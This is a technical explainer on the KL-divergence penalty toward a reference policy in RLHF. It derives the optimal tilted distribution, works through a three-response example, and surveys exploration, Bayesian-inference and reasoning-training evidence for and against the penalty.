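# What a KL penalty toward a reference policy does during preference optimization

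## The penalized objective and its ideal solution

Preference optimization is a late stage of language model training in which developers use people's judgements of the model's responses to change how it responds. By then, the developers have trained the model on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and usually also on a smaller set of good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The common method for the preference stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model generates responses, a second model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

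Training nearly always subtracts a penalty from the score when the model moves away from a fixed copy of itself, usually the one that training started from. The penalty measures this movement by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most RLHF implementations use this penalty as of 2026. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) notes that some recent work drops it as too conservative when training on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers have explained the penalty in at least four ways, all based on one formula.

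### From comparisons to a reward

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, where each action is a whole response. The policy being trained is π. Training penalizes π for moving away from the reference policy π0, which is a frozen copy of the model.

Suppose a prompt allows only three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, respectively, but people like C best and A least.

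Developers turn such tastes into numbers by collecting comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, so their labelers picked the best of four responses instead. In the follow-up by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers read a Reddit post with two summaries of it and chose the better one; the published dataset holds more than 64,000 of these choices. A reward model then learns to predict the choices. It is itself a language model, with a new output layer that yields a single number, the reward r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the numbers to the choices:

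P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)]

If A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, the formula predicts that people choose B over A 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's actual choices as probable as possible.

Only the difference between two rewards affects the predicted preference, so comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant, which may differ from prompt to prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that two rewards that differ by such a constant have the same optimal policy under the penalized objective.

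A more serious limitation of a reward model is that it estimates people's choices, which are an imperfect sign of quality. The proxy reward is the score that training maximizes, and the true reward is the quality that developers want that score to measure. Ziegler and colleagues encountered this difference when they trained models to summarize Reddit posts. Labelers preferred one model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, but that model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The team suspected that labelers had mainly checked for copying because doing so is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate.

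### The penalty and its direction

With a reward in hand, the obvious course is to maximize its average. For the three responses, the best policy would then answer C every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the same thing happens with any reward that has a single highest-scoring text, and that neither a perfect reward nor perfect exploration would prevent it. The penalized objective is

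J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

The average E runs over prompts and over responses drawn from π. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β holds the policy closer to the reference. The divergence itself is also an average over responses drawn from π:

KL(π‖π0) = E[log π(y|x) − log π0(y|x)]

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. At a divergence of 1 nat, responses sampled from π are, on geometric average, about 2.7 times as probable under π as under π0. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical.

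KL divergence is not symmetric, so the order of the two policies matters. The objective uses reverse KL, which averages over π. Forward KL, written KL(π0‖π), averages over the reference. Reverse KL is large when a policy often produces what the reference almost never produces, and small when a policy only stops producing something rare. If the policy stopped producing C and kept A and B in their old proportion, its reverse KL from the reference would be 0.01 nats, while its forward KL would be infinite. A policy that always answered C would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats.

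No one can sum over every possible text, so training estimates the divergence from samples. The policy generates a response, both models compute how probable that response is, and the training program corrects the reward by the difference:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π0(y|x)]

Ziegler et al. and Stiennon et al. both trained on this corrected reward. On average the correction lowers the reward, but it raises the reward for any response that has become less likely than it was under the reference, because the logarithm is then negative.

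### The tilted distribution

It takes only a few lines of algebra to find the policy that maximizes J. The average over prompts splits into a separate problem for each prompt, so one prompt is enough, and x can drop out of the notation. Written as a sum over responses, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log π(y) + β log π0(y)]

Now take −β outside the sum, and write r(y)/β as the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), so that everything sits inside one logarithm:

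J(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / (π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β))]

This would already be a KL divergence if the expression under the inner fraction line were a probability distribution. It isn't, because its values do not in general add up to 1. They add up to

Z = Σ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

and division by Z repairs that:

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z · π*(y) back into the sum gives the identity from which most of the theory follows:

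J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the one best policy, and β log Z is the highest value of J. This argument works only if Z is finite, which Dymetman ensures by assuming that the reward has an upper bound.

The best policy π* is the tilted distribution, which is the reference policy with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. The divergence from π0 in the objective is easy to confuse with the divergence from π* in the identity. A good policy should diverge somewhat from π0 despite the penalty, but any divergence from π* is error. Real networks cannot represent every distribution, and Dymetman concludes from the identity that, among the policies a network can represent, the one with the highest J has the smallest reverse KL from π*. Korbak and colleagues interpret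 the same identity as a statement about Bayesian inference.

Essentially the same analysis applies when a language model produces a response token by token. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the divergence over whole responses is a sum of per-token contributions. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the identity for sequences of decisions in general: a policy's shortfall is β times the KL divergence between the trajectories it produces and those of the optimal policy.

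A second derivation uses calculus. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative of J to zero under the constraint that probabilities add up to 1, which gives the same value of r(y) − β log[π*(y)/π0(y)] for every response. This expression is the corrected reward R, so at the ideal solution every response has the same corrected reward, β log Z, regardless of its probability or its original reward. If one response had a higher corrected reward than another, shifting some probability toward it would raise J.

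For any two responses, Z cancels from the ratio of their probabilities:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π0(y₁) / π0(y₂)] · exp[(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β]

This formula multiplies the reference odds of two responses by a factor that depends only on their reward gap divided by β. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change the policy, which is why the indeterminacy in the Bradley–Terry model was harmless. Doubling both β and every reward also leaves it unchanged, so a value of β means little without the scale of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues kept that scale steady by normalizing their reward model to mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference policy's responses. Two responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds at every β. A response with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability under the new one.

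### The three responses worked out

The formulas give the following ideal policies for A, B and C. The coefficient decreases down the rows, from so large that the policy stays at the reference policy to so small that the penalty has no effect.

| β | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL(π*‖π0), nats | Best J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
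| 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 0.2 | 0.004 | 0.057 | 0.939 | 1.94 | 4.22 | 1.09 |
| near 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4.61 | 2 |

Under the reference policy, A is 90 times as likely as C. At β = 1, the reward gap of 2 multiplies C's odds against A by e², about 7.4, so A remains far more likely. At β = 0.2, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and A's probability falls close to zero. The two are equally likely when exp(2/β) = 90, at a β of about 0.44. Because the factor depends exponentially on 1/β, the policy can change substantially over a fairly narrow range of β. For example, halving β from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the KL divergence by more than seven.

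The row for β = 0.5 also illustrates the identity. The ideal policy reaches a J of 0.37, and the reference has 0.11. A policy that always answers C receives the full reward of 2 but loses 0.5 × 4.61 to the divergence penalty. Its J is therefore −0.30, which is worse than the reference without any training and 0.68 below the optimum. The identity gives the same gap, since 0.5 × log(1/0.26) is also about 0.68. Under the ideal policy, the corrected rewards of A, B and C all equal 0.37. For example, A has a reward of 0 plus a bonus for being less likely than under the reference, while C has a reward of 2 minus a deduction of 1.63.

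π* is easy to compute by hand for three responses, but the sum in Z is infeasible for real text. The language model in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and for some tasks wrote continuations of 24 tokens, which allows more than 10¹¹² different texts. For one artificial task with a known reward, they could still approximate the optimum by drawing many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them by exp(r/β). This works only for small divergences, because at larger ones the good continuations are too rare to appear in the sample. Where the comparison was possible, their policies fell well short of the ideal reward after two million training continuations, and longer training closed most of the gap. A given training run may not reach the tilted distribution, even though that distribution maximizes the objective.

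### Where the penalty came from

The formula predates its use on language models. Emanuel Todorov and Hilbert Kappen developed it in the mid-2000s in control theory, the study of how to steer a system at the lowest cost. In *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, Todorov considered a system that moves randomly between states and a controller that can change the probabilities of those moves. The cost of control is the KL divergence between the changed probabilities and the original ones. Todorov compared this to the controller agreeing to a price for each possible next state before a move, then paying the price of the state that occurs. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) observes that the problem would be trivial without a control cost, because the controller would send the system straight to the lowest-cost state, which is the counterpart of always answering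 C.

Todorov chose this cost largely because it makes the Bellman equation linear. That equation defines the optimal value of each state and is normally hard to solve. The best behaviour is then the original probabilities multiplied by an exponential of how good each next state is, which is the same form as π*. *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem* (Kappen, Gómez and Opper, 2009) named the family KL control and derived the solution for whole trajectories, where the lowest possible cost is −log Z.

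Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied the idea to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a network to continue melodies, froze a copy of it, and trained another copy on the rules of music theory with a KL penalty toward the frozen one. They did the same for strings that encode molecules. Their objective, E[r]/c − KL, is J divided by β, with c in place of β. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data and keep its output varied, and they did not fully trust hand-written rewards. They also tried a simpler method that adds log π0 to the reward but omits the matching −log π. Its optimal policy is deterministic. For the three responses at β = 0.5, that policy would always choose A, whereas the optimal policy under the KL penalty spreads probability over all three.

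Ziegler and colleagues took the penalty from this work and combined it with a reward model learned from human choices and a language model of 774 million parameters. The penalty served three purposes. It acts as an entropy bonus, a term that rewards a policy for spreading its probability, and it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid. For their style tasks, it was also part of the task, since labelers judged only the style and the penalty was meant to keep the text coherent and on topic. Stiennon and colleagues kept the first two purposes.

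Later writers have distinguished these purposes and added others, and four readings stand out. In the first, the penalty encourages exploration by keeping probability on responses that training would otherwise abandon too early. In the Bayesian reading, which Korbak and colleagues defend, the reference policy is the prior, the reward is the evidence and π* is the posterior. Researchers on bounded rationality, the study of decision-makers with limited capacity, treat the penalty as the effort of processing information, with every nat of departure from default behaviour requiring more of it. In the fourth reading, the penalty protects against reward errors. A reward model is reliable only near the responses it learned from, and the penalty keeps the policy near them. All four readings share the objective J and the solution π*. For a given reference, reward and β, a perfectly trained policy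 would be the same under each, so any practical disagreement has to be about how to choose those three things or what happens when training stops short of π*.

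## The penalty as a push to explore

A learner explores when it tries actions of unknown value instead of repeating the best one it has found. Stiennon and colleagues gave two purposes for the KL penalty in their summarization training, the first of which was exploration. They described the penalty as "an entropy bonus, encouraging the policy to explore", and said it also deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. Expanding the penalty algebraically gives exactly such an entropy bonus, but also a second term that works against exploration.

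### Entropy inside the penalty

The entropy of a policy, H(π) = −E[log π(y)], measures how widely the policy spreads its probability. It is zero for a policy that always gives the same response, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n responses are all equally likely. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

−KL(π‖π0) = −E[log π(y)] + E[log π0(y)] = H(π) + E[log π0(y)]

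so the penalized objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] + β · H(π) + β · E[log π0(y)]

The first two terms alone are the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a learner earns reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. If the reference policy is uniform over n responses, the last term is the constant −β log n and doesn't affect the best policy. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats an entropy bonus as the special case of a KL penalty with a uniform reference.

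Randomness helps because a model in reinforcement learning gets a reward only for the responses it samples. In the example of A, B and C, the best response, C, has a reference probability of only 1%. A batch of 16 responses sampled from the reference has about a 15% chance of including C. Most batches contain only A and B, so training raises B at the expense of the other two. If C's probability falls to 0.01%, its chance of appearing in a batch drops to 0.16%, and in practice the model can no longer learn to prefer it.

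The penalty counteracts this. At β = 1, a response that has fallen to a hundredth of its reference probability gets a bonus of log 100, or 4.6, which is more than the reward gap between A and C. Responses that have become more probable than under the reference get a deduction, so the penalty has an effect even in batches without C.

Large training runs do suffer from the entropy collapse that an entropy bonus is meant to prevent. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. In early runs with standard algorithms, the policy's entropy fell quickly and the sampled answers to some problems became nearly identical. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without a KL penalty on a 104-billion-parameter model. Without the penalty, entropy collapsed and the reward eventually crashed.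 With it, entropy did not collapse and the reward rose steadily, and the team credited the penalty with preserving the model's capacity to explore. This is probably the best experimental support for the view that the penalty encourages exploration.

### The reference term

The last term of the decomposition, β · E[log π0(y)], lowers the objective whenever the policy produces something that the reference finds unlikely. For A, B and C, log π0 is −0.1, −2.4 and −4.6. Adding these numbers to the rewards at β = 1 gives −0.1, −1.4 and −2.6, which reverses the order of the three responses. Without the entropy term, the best policy would always answer A. The full penalty is less extreme, but it still differs greatly from an entropy bonus of the same strength:

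| Policy | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Best under the KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Best under an entropy bonus, β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

The entropy bonus gives C about 67%, and the KL penalty gives it about 6%. The difference is clearer when all rewards are zero, as they might be before a learner has found anything good. The entropy bonus then favours trying all three responses equally often, while the KL penalty favours returning to 90%, 9% and 1%.

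A defender of the exploration reading can answer that trying everything equally often makes no sense for text. A policy that picks each of 24 tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 has an entropy of about 260 nats. At β = 1, the entropy bonus for this random text would exceed any reward on a normalized scale. The reference term prevents this by limiting the search to text that reads like language. That is an advantage, but a defender who relies on it gives up much of the original claim, because the penalty then preserves whatever variety the reference already had and gives no push toward responses that the reference rarely produces.

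*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports results consistent with this. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts at several values of the coefficient β. Larger values kept the policy closer to the reference, which the paper describes as trading exploration for safety. It also notes that the penalty controls how far a policy moves, regardless of direction.

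The collapse onto a single text that Korbak and colleagues describe would occur even if training sampled uniformly from all possible texts, so better exploration would not prevent it. If the KL penalty were only an aid to exploration, developers could switch it off once training had found the best response. But switching it off would change the ideal policy from the tilted distribution to one that always answers C. Anyone who wants the final policy to stay spread out therefore needs a reason for the penalty other than exploration.

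### Random and directed exploration

Even a pure entropy bonus is a crude way to explore. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) criticizes a family of methods known as "RL as inference". These methods treat the exponential of an action's expected reward as proportional to the probability that the action is optimal, which leads to entropy bonuses and to policies of the tilted form. The expected reward is a best estimate that leaves out the learner's epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove, so the policy cannot favour actions that would reduce that uncertainty.

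Their simplest example has N actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, and which of the two is unknown at the start. All the others give very slightly less than 1. A sensible learner tries the second action once. If the reward is 2, the learner repeats that action forever. If it is −2, the learner has lost 3 compared with taking the first action, and never tries the second again. If the two cases are equally likely, the average loss is 1.5.

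A policy with an entropy bonus behaves very differently. The second action has an expected reward of 0, so the policy ranks it below all the others, although it is the only one worth investigating. With 100 actions and a coefficient of 1, the policy picks it about once in 270 tries, less often than a uniformly random choice would. Lowering the coefficient to 0.2 reduces that to about once in 14,600 tries. O'Donoghue and colleagues found that the loss from this approach grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. Thompson sampling had an average loss of 2 however many actions there were. In that method, the learner draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were true.

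The gap widens when a reward depends on a long series of correct choices. In the DeepSea test, the learner starts in the top-left corner of a grid and drops one row per step, moving left or right. Each step to the right gives a small negative reward, and the only positive reward is in the bottom-right corner, so the learner has to go right every time to reach it. Random moves reach that corner about once in 2^N attempts on a grid of N rows, or about once in a million for 20 rows. In experiments with lookup tables and with neural networks, learning with an entropy bonus scaled badly with grid size. Thompson sampling did well, as did K-learning, which modifies the inference approach by adding a bonus for actions that the learner has seldom tried.

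Replacing the uniform reference with a language model still doesn't account for how much evidence lies behind a score, because the tilted distribution depends only on π0, r and β, and none of these measures that evidence. If two responses have the same score and the same reference probability, the penalty treats them identically, even if one score is based on thousands of similar comparisons and the other is a guess. The criticism is strongest where developers are still collecting human judgements and have to decide which responses to show people. It matters less once the reward model is fixed, because the model can then score any sampled response, and training only has to find the good ones. O'Donoghue and colleagues themselves say that the inference methods work extremely well where efficient exploration is not the bottleneck.

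### Coverage

Whether exploration is a bottleneck depends largely on the reference policy. Zhao and colleagues proved that, with a good enough reference, training on the penalized objective needs no deliberate exploration. They studied a simplified problem in which a policy receives a prompt, gives a response and gets a noisy rating. In earlier analyses, the number of ratings needed to bring J within ε of its maximum grew as 1/ε², the same as without a penalty. Zhao and colleagues reduced this to 1/ε for small ε, so cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes ten times as many ratings instead of a hundred times.

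Their algorithm has two stages:

1. Sample responses from the reference policy, collect ratings, fit a reward function to them, and compute the tilted distribution for that function.
2. Sample more responses from this new policy, collect ratings, refit the reward function on all the data, and output the tilted distribution for the improved fit.

Neither stage contains a bonus for untried responses. The number of ratings in the second stage grows as 1/(βε), and the number in the first hardly depends on ε. The improvement comes from the shape of the penalized objective. Without a penalty, a small error in the estimated reward can flip the policy from one response to another, and the bound on the loss is proportional to the error. With the penalty, the policy shifts smoothly, and near the optimum the loss is proportional to the square of the error. The squared error shrinks as 1/n with n ratings,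 so the number of ratings needed grows as 1/ε. Zhao and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which means that in the worst case no algorithm can do better by more than constant factors. Together, the bounds imply that the gain appears only once ε is smaller than about β.

All of this assumes coverage, which means that ratings of the reference policy's responses provide enough information about the rewards of all other responses. The coverage coefficient D² is the largest possible ratio of two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement on one response to their average squared disagreement over responses drawn from the reference. If the rewards of A, B and C are unrelated, two functions can differ only on C, which makes up 1% of the reference's responses, so D² is 100. For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, D² would be a million. D² can be far smaller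 if rewards depend on a few shared features, because ratings of common responses then carry information about rare ones.

The first stage needs a number of ratings proportional to D²/β² to estimate every reward to within about β of the truth. The intermediate policy then gives every response a probability within a constant factor of the ideal one, so the second stage can sample the responses that matter. If C never appears in the first stage and nothing else provides information about it, its estimated reward may be far too low. The second stage will then seldom sample it either, and the algorithm has no way to recover. Zhao and colleagues extended the proof from ratings to pairwise comparisons, but this introduces a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

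The theorem supports the exploration reading less than it may seem to. It measures the shortfall in J, which already includes the penalty, so a policy that gives C only 6% can have no shortfall. The penalty reduces the number of ratings needed because it sets an easier target, close to responses the reference already produces, so the task requires less exploration.

### Critical tokens

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied a task that requires a model to depart from its reference policy. They trained a GPT-2 model with 85 million parameters to add numbers of up to N digits, writing out each step. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on numbers one or two digits longer, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Most of the written-out steps were the same as before. Success depended on a few "critical tokens", where the model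 had to process the extra digit but tended to continue as if the number were shorter. An error there always made the final answer wrong. The model was also noticeably less certain at these tokens than elsewhere.

Despite their paper's title, the researchers kept the penalty but changed its weight. They multiplied each token's penalty by a measure of the reference model's certainty about that token, raised to an adjustable power. The certainty is 1 if the reference is sure of the next token and 0 if it considers all tokens equally likely. With a power of 10, a certainty of 0.8 reduces the penalty to about a tenth of its original size. The policy therefore stays close to the reference where the reference is confident and can move more freely elsewhere.

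The main comparison used a model pretrained on up to seven digits and then trained on eight. The reweighted penalty clearly outperformed the standard one over a wide range of powers. With reweighting, the probability of choosing correctly at critical tokens rose and stayed high. Under the standard penalty, it often fell back to its starting level, probably because the penalty was pulling it there. This is direct evidence that the ordinary penalty hindered a discovery, though only for a tiny model and an artificial task. The researchers acknowledge that reweighting does not help where the reference is confident and wrong.

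### Reasoning training without the penalty

Developers have tested the penalty on a much larger scale in training models to reason. The reward is usually verifiable, meaning a program checks the final answer. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Its original form includes a KL penalty toward a reference model, but many later recipes drop the penalty by setting β to zero.

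*DAPO* argues that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started. Its system scored 50% on AIME 2024, a mathematics contest, against 30% for plain GRPO. The penalty's effect can't be isolated from that gain, because the system also added several other techniques and the paper reports no separate test of removing the KL term. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) drops the penalty because a program that checks answers, unlike a learned reward model, stays accurate however far the policy moves. This argument is about the penalty as insurance against reward model errors and has little to do with exploration. The paper also notes that training without a reference model saves memory and computation.

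Several teams did test the term by itself, and in most of these tests it slowed learning:

- Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty in the reward, with the penalty as a separate loss, and with neither. The run with neither had the best average score on three benchmarks and the greatest growth in response length. It used no entropy bonus either.
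- The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a second stage of training with β at 0.001 or at zero. The penalty pulled the policy back until its divergence from the reference was close to zero. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accuracy on AIME 2024 then stopped improving.
- In *Kevin* (2025), a project on writing code for graphics processors, a coefficient of 0.001 made the reward level off. The researchers had hoped that the penalty would prevent nonsensical output, and they got the stability they wanted by limiting the size of updates instead.

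In another experiment, the penalty made almost no difference. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports that a model with an initial average accuracy of 41.5% on five mathematics benchmarks reached 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it.

In other runs, removing the penalty was harmful. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without it and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *APO* (2025), a model that reasons about images learned faster without the penalty, but its performance later declined, while the run with the penalty kept improving.

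The penalty probably did not prevent these collapses by encouraging exploration. Tang and colleagues also used a coefficient of 0.0001. At that value, the tilted distribution multiplies the odds of a correct answer against a wrong one by e^10,000 if their rewards differ by 1, so the ideal policy makes practically no unsuccessful attempts. Any benefit must come from what the penalty does during training, before the policy reaches that ideal. Their measurements suggest a mechanism. One program generated the model's answers and another computed the updates, and rounding made their probabilities for each token differ slightly. Without the penalty, this difference grew without limit as entropy collapsed. The penalty kept both the difference and the entropy under control. This looks more like numerical stability than a search for new answers, although the policy could not have explored if it had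 collapsed.

Even a coefficient this small can hold a policy back. When the answers in a GRPO group are all correct or all wrong, each answer's reward equals the group average, so the reward contributes nothing to the update. Only the penalty remains, and it pulls the policy toward the reference. This may partly explain why the Skywork policy moved back so quickly.

Some teams now use the penalty early in training and remove it later. *KairosVL* (2026), which trains a model to reason about time series, found that using the penalty only in the first of two training rounds worked better than using it in both or neither. Tang and colleagues kept the penalty in the first stage of training their trillion-parameter model for stability, then removed it in the second because it would "unnecessarily restrict further exploration".

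Some recent work still trains without a KL term. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), for example, uses *DAPO*'s objective by default. These recipes encourage exploration in other ways. Standard algorithms limit how much a token's probability can rise in one update, typically to 1.2 times its old value. A token with probability 0.01 can reach only 0.012, while the limit hardly affects one at 0.9. *DAPO* raised the limit to 1.28 times, which kept entropy higher and increased the AIME score from 36% to 38%. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) adds an explicit exploration reward. In a test on 500 mathematics problems, removing that reward lowered single-try accuracy from 65.6% to 62.0% and the share of problems solved at least once in 16 tries from 80.6% to 79.6%.

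## The penalty as a prior

Some teams remove the penalty late in training, which makes sense if the penalty is only an aid to exploration, but less sense if the reference policy contains knowledge that the trained model should keep. On the Bayesian reading, the reference policy is the prior (the beliefs held before seeing the evidence), the reward is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior (the beliefs after seeing it). Under Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a hypothesis is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true.

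### Control as inference

A reward is a number, but Bayes' rule needs a probability. Control as inference, a framework that treats decisions as problems of probability, provides one by definition. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a binary variable O, which equals 1 if the behaviour is optimal and 0 if it isn't. For a single response, its probability is

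P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y)/β)

A probability can't exceed 1, so this requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the highest reward from all of them achieves that without affecting the result. In the example of A, B and C, the rewards become −2, −1 and 0. With the reference policy as the prior and β = 1, Bayes' rule gives:

| Response | Prior | P(O = 1 given y) | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
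| A | 0.90 | 0.135 | 0.122 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.368 | 0.033 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.06 |

Dividing each product by their total, 0.165, gives the posterior, which is exactly the tilted distribution at β = 1. If we draw responses from the reference policy and keep each one with probability exp(r/β), the kept responses also follow the posterior. At β = 1, we would keep every C, about one B in three and about one A in seven, or about one response in six overall. At β = 0.2, we would keep only about one response in 94, and most of those would be C.

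Training a network is another way to approach the posterior. In variational inference, one picks a family of manageable distributions and looks for the member closest to the posterior. The total of 0.165 is P(O = 1), the probability that a response drawn from the reference is optimal, and statisticians call it the evidence. No one can compute it for real text, but every policy π provides a lower bound on its logarithm:

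log P(O = 1) = log Σ π(y) · [π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

≥ Σ π(y) · log[π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

= E[r(y)]/β − KL(π‖π0)

The second line follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The third line is the evidence lower bound, which equals J/β, so maximizing the penalized objective maximizes this bound. The gap between the log evidence and the bound is KL(π‖π*), the policy's divergence from the posterior. In the example, the log evidence is −1.80. The reference policy gives a bound of −1.89, while a policy that always answers C gives −4.61 and is therefore much further from the posterior. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) uses this relationship to justify ranking training methods by their penalized reward.

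The construction goes wrong when the outcome of an action is random, because conditioning on O = 1 also changes the probabilities of events that the model doesn't control. Suppose a safe action always has a reward of −1, and a risky action has a reward of either 0 or −10, with equal probability. The risky action's average reward is −5, but with equal priors and β = 1, the posterior gives it a probability of 58%, because the posterior describes which action someone probably took if things went well. Levine calls this risk-seeking and corrects it by requiring random events to keep their true probabilities, which cuts the risky action's share to about 2%. The problem doesn't arise when a model writes a single response, because adding a token to a text has only one possible outcome, but it can arise when a model uses tools or talks with a person.

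### The argument of Korbak, Perez and Buckley

Korbak and colleagues argue that a language model, as a generative model, should capture a varied distribution of texts, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning only has to pick the best action. They therefore object to a model collapsing onto the top-scoring text, even if that text really is the best one. They acknowledge that someone who asks for a translation or a summary may want only one good output, but argue that the full distribution is still useful. It shows how uncertain the model is, and methods that combine many samples often do better than the single most probable output.

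If the reference policy's distribution matters, preference training should change it only as much as the preferences require. Korbak and colleagues treat this as Bayesian inference and derive the penalized objective from the evidence lower bound. On this account, the penalty is an essential part of the objective rather than an extra term developers added to keep training under control, because without it there would be no posterior to approximate.

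They also separate two tasks: choosing a target distribution, which they call modelling, and approximating it, which they call inference. This distinction helps developers diagnose failures. If a model that matched the target would behave badly, they need to change the reward, the reference or β. If it would behave well but the trained model doesn't, they need a better way to approximate the target, which doesn't have to involve reinforcement learning or any training of the language model.

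*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents built on commercial models whose parameters the researchers couldn't access. It uses the unmodified model as the prior and trains a separate, lightweight network to predict future reward. The method runs several attempts at a task in parallel, and at certain steps it drops unpromising attempts and duplicates promising ones. As the number of attempts grows, the distribution of surviving attempts approaches the posterior. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, the method beat prompting, and with more computation it also beat GRPO.

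This is good evidence that the target and the algorithm are separable. But Hwang and colleagues wanted the single best attempt, which is no longer a random draw from the posterior, and they used the spread of the distribution to find a good one. Spread serves the same purpose for any question with one right answer, where there is little reason to want a random response. Where variety matters, developers could reward it directly by scoring sets of responses together. Whether the distribution is worth preserving for its own sake therefore depends on what the model is for.

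Korbak and colleagues argue that reward maximization without divergence minimization makes language models degenerate, while divergence minimization without reinforcement learning works well. They call this a double dissociation. Their example of a method without reinforcement learning is generative distributional control, which minimizes forward KL from an explicit target and gets results comparable to penalized reinforcement learning. They conclude that divergence minimization explains the success of RLHF and question whether reinforcement learning is the right framework.

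This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The penalized objective can be written as reward minus a penalty or as a divergence from π*, and no experiment on it can show which description explains why it works. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) notes that generative distributional control, which also reweights a pretrained model according to what people want, has targets similar in form to those of RLHF. The comparison shows that the reference matters, but both successful methods also need a signal about preferences. The claim about degeneration has also weakened since 2022, because many teams now train reasoning models without a penalty. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents a run with β = 0 as an example of healthy training.

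### Whether a reward is evidence

In some cases, a reward is evidence. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log probability that a text is inoffensive. At β = 1, exponentiating the reward gives back that probability, and the tilted distribution is the reference model conditioned on the text being inoffensive. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the probability, as if two independent judges had each found the text inoffensive, so the inverse of β works like a number of judgements. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) recommends that developers design rewards this way, by asking people how likely an output is to have some property and using the logarithm of the answer as the reward. Failing that, it suggests a bounded reward, which limits the size of the update.

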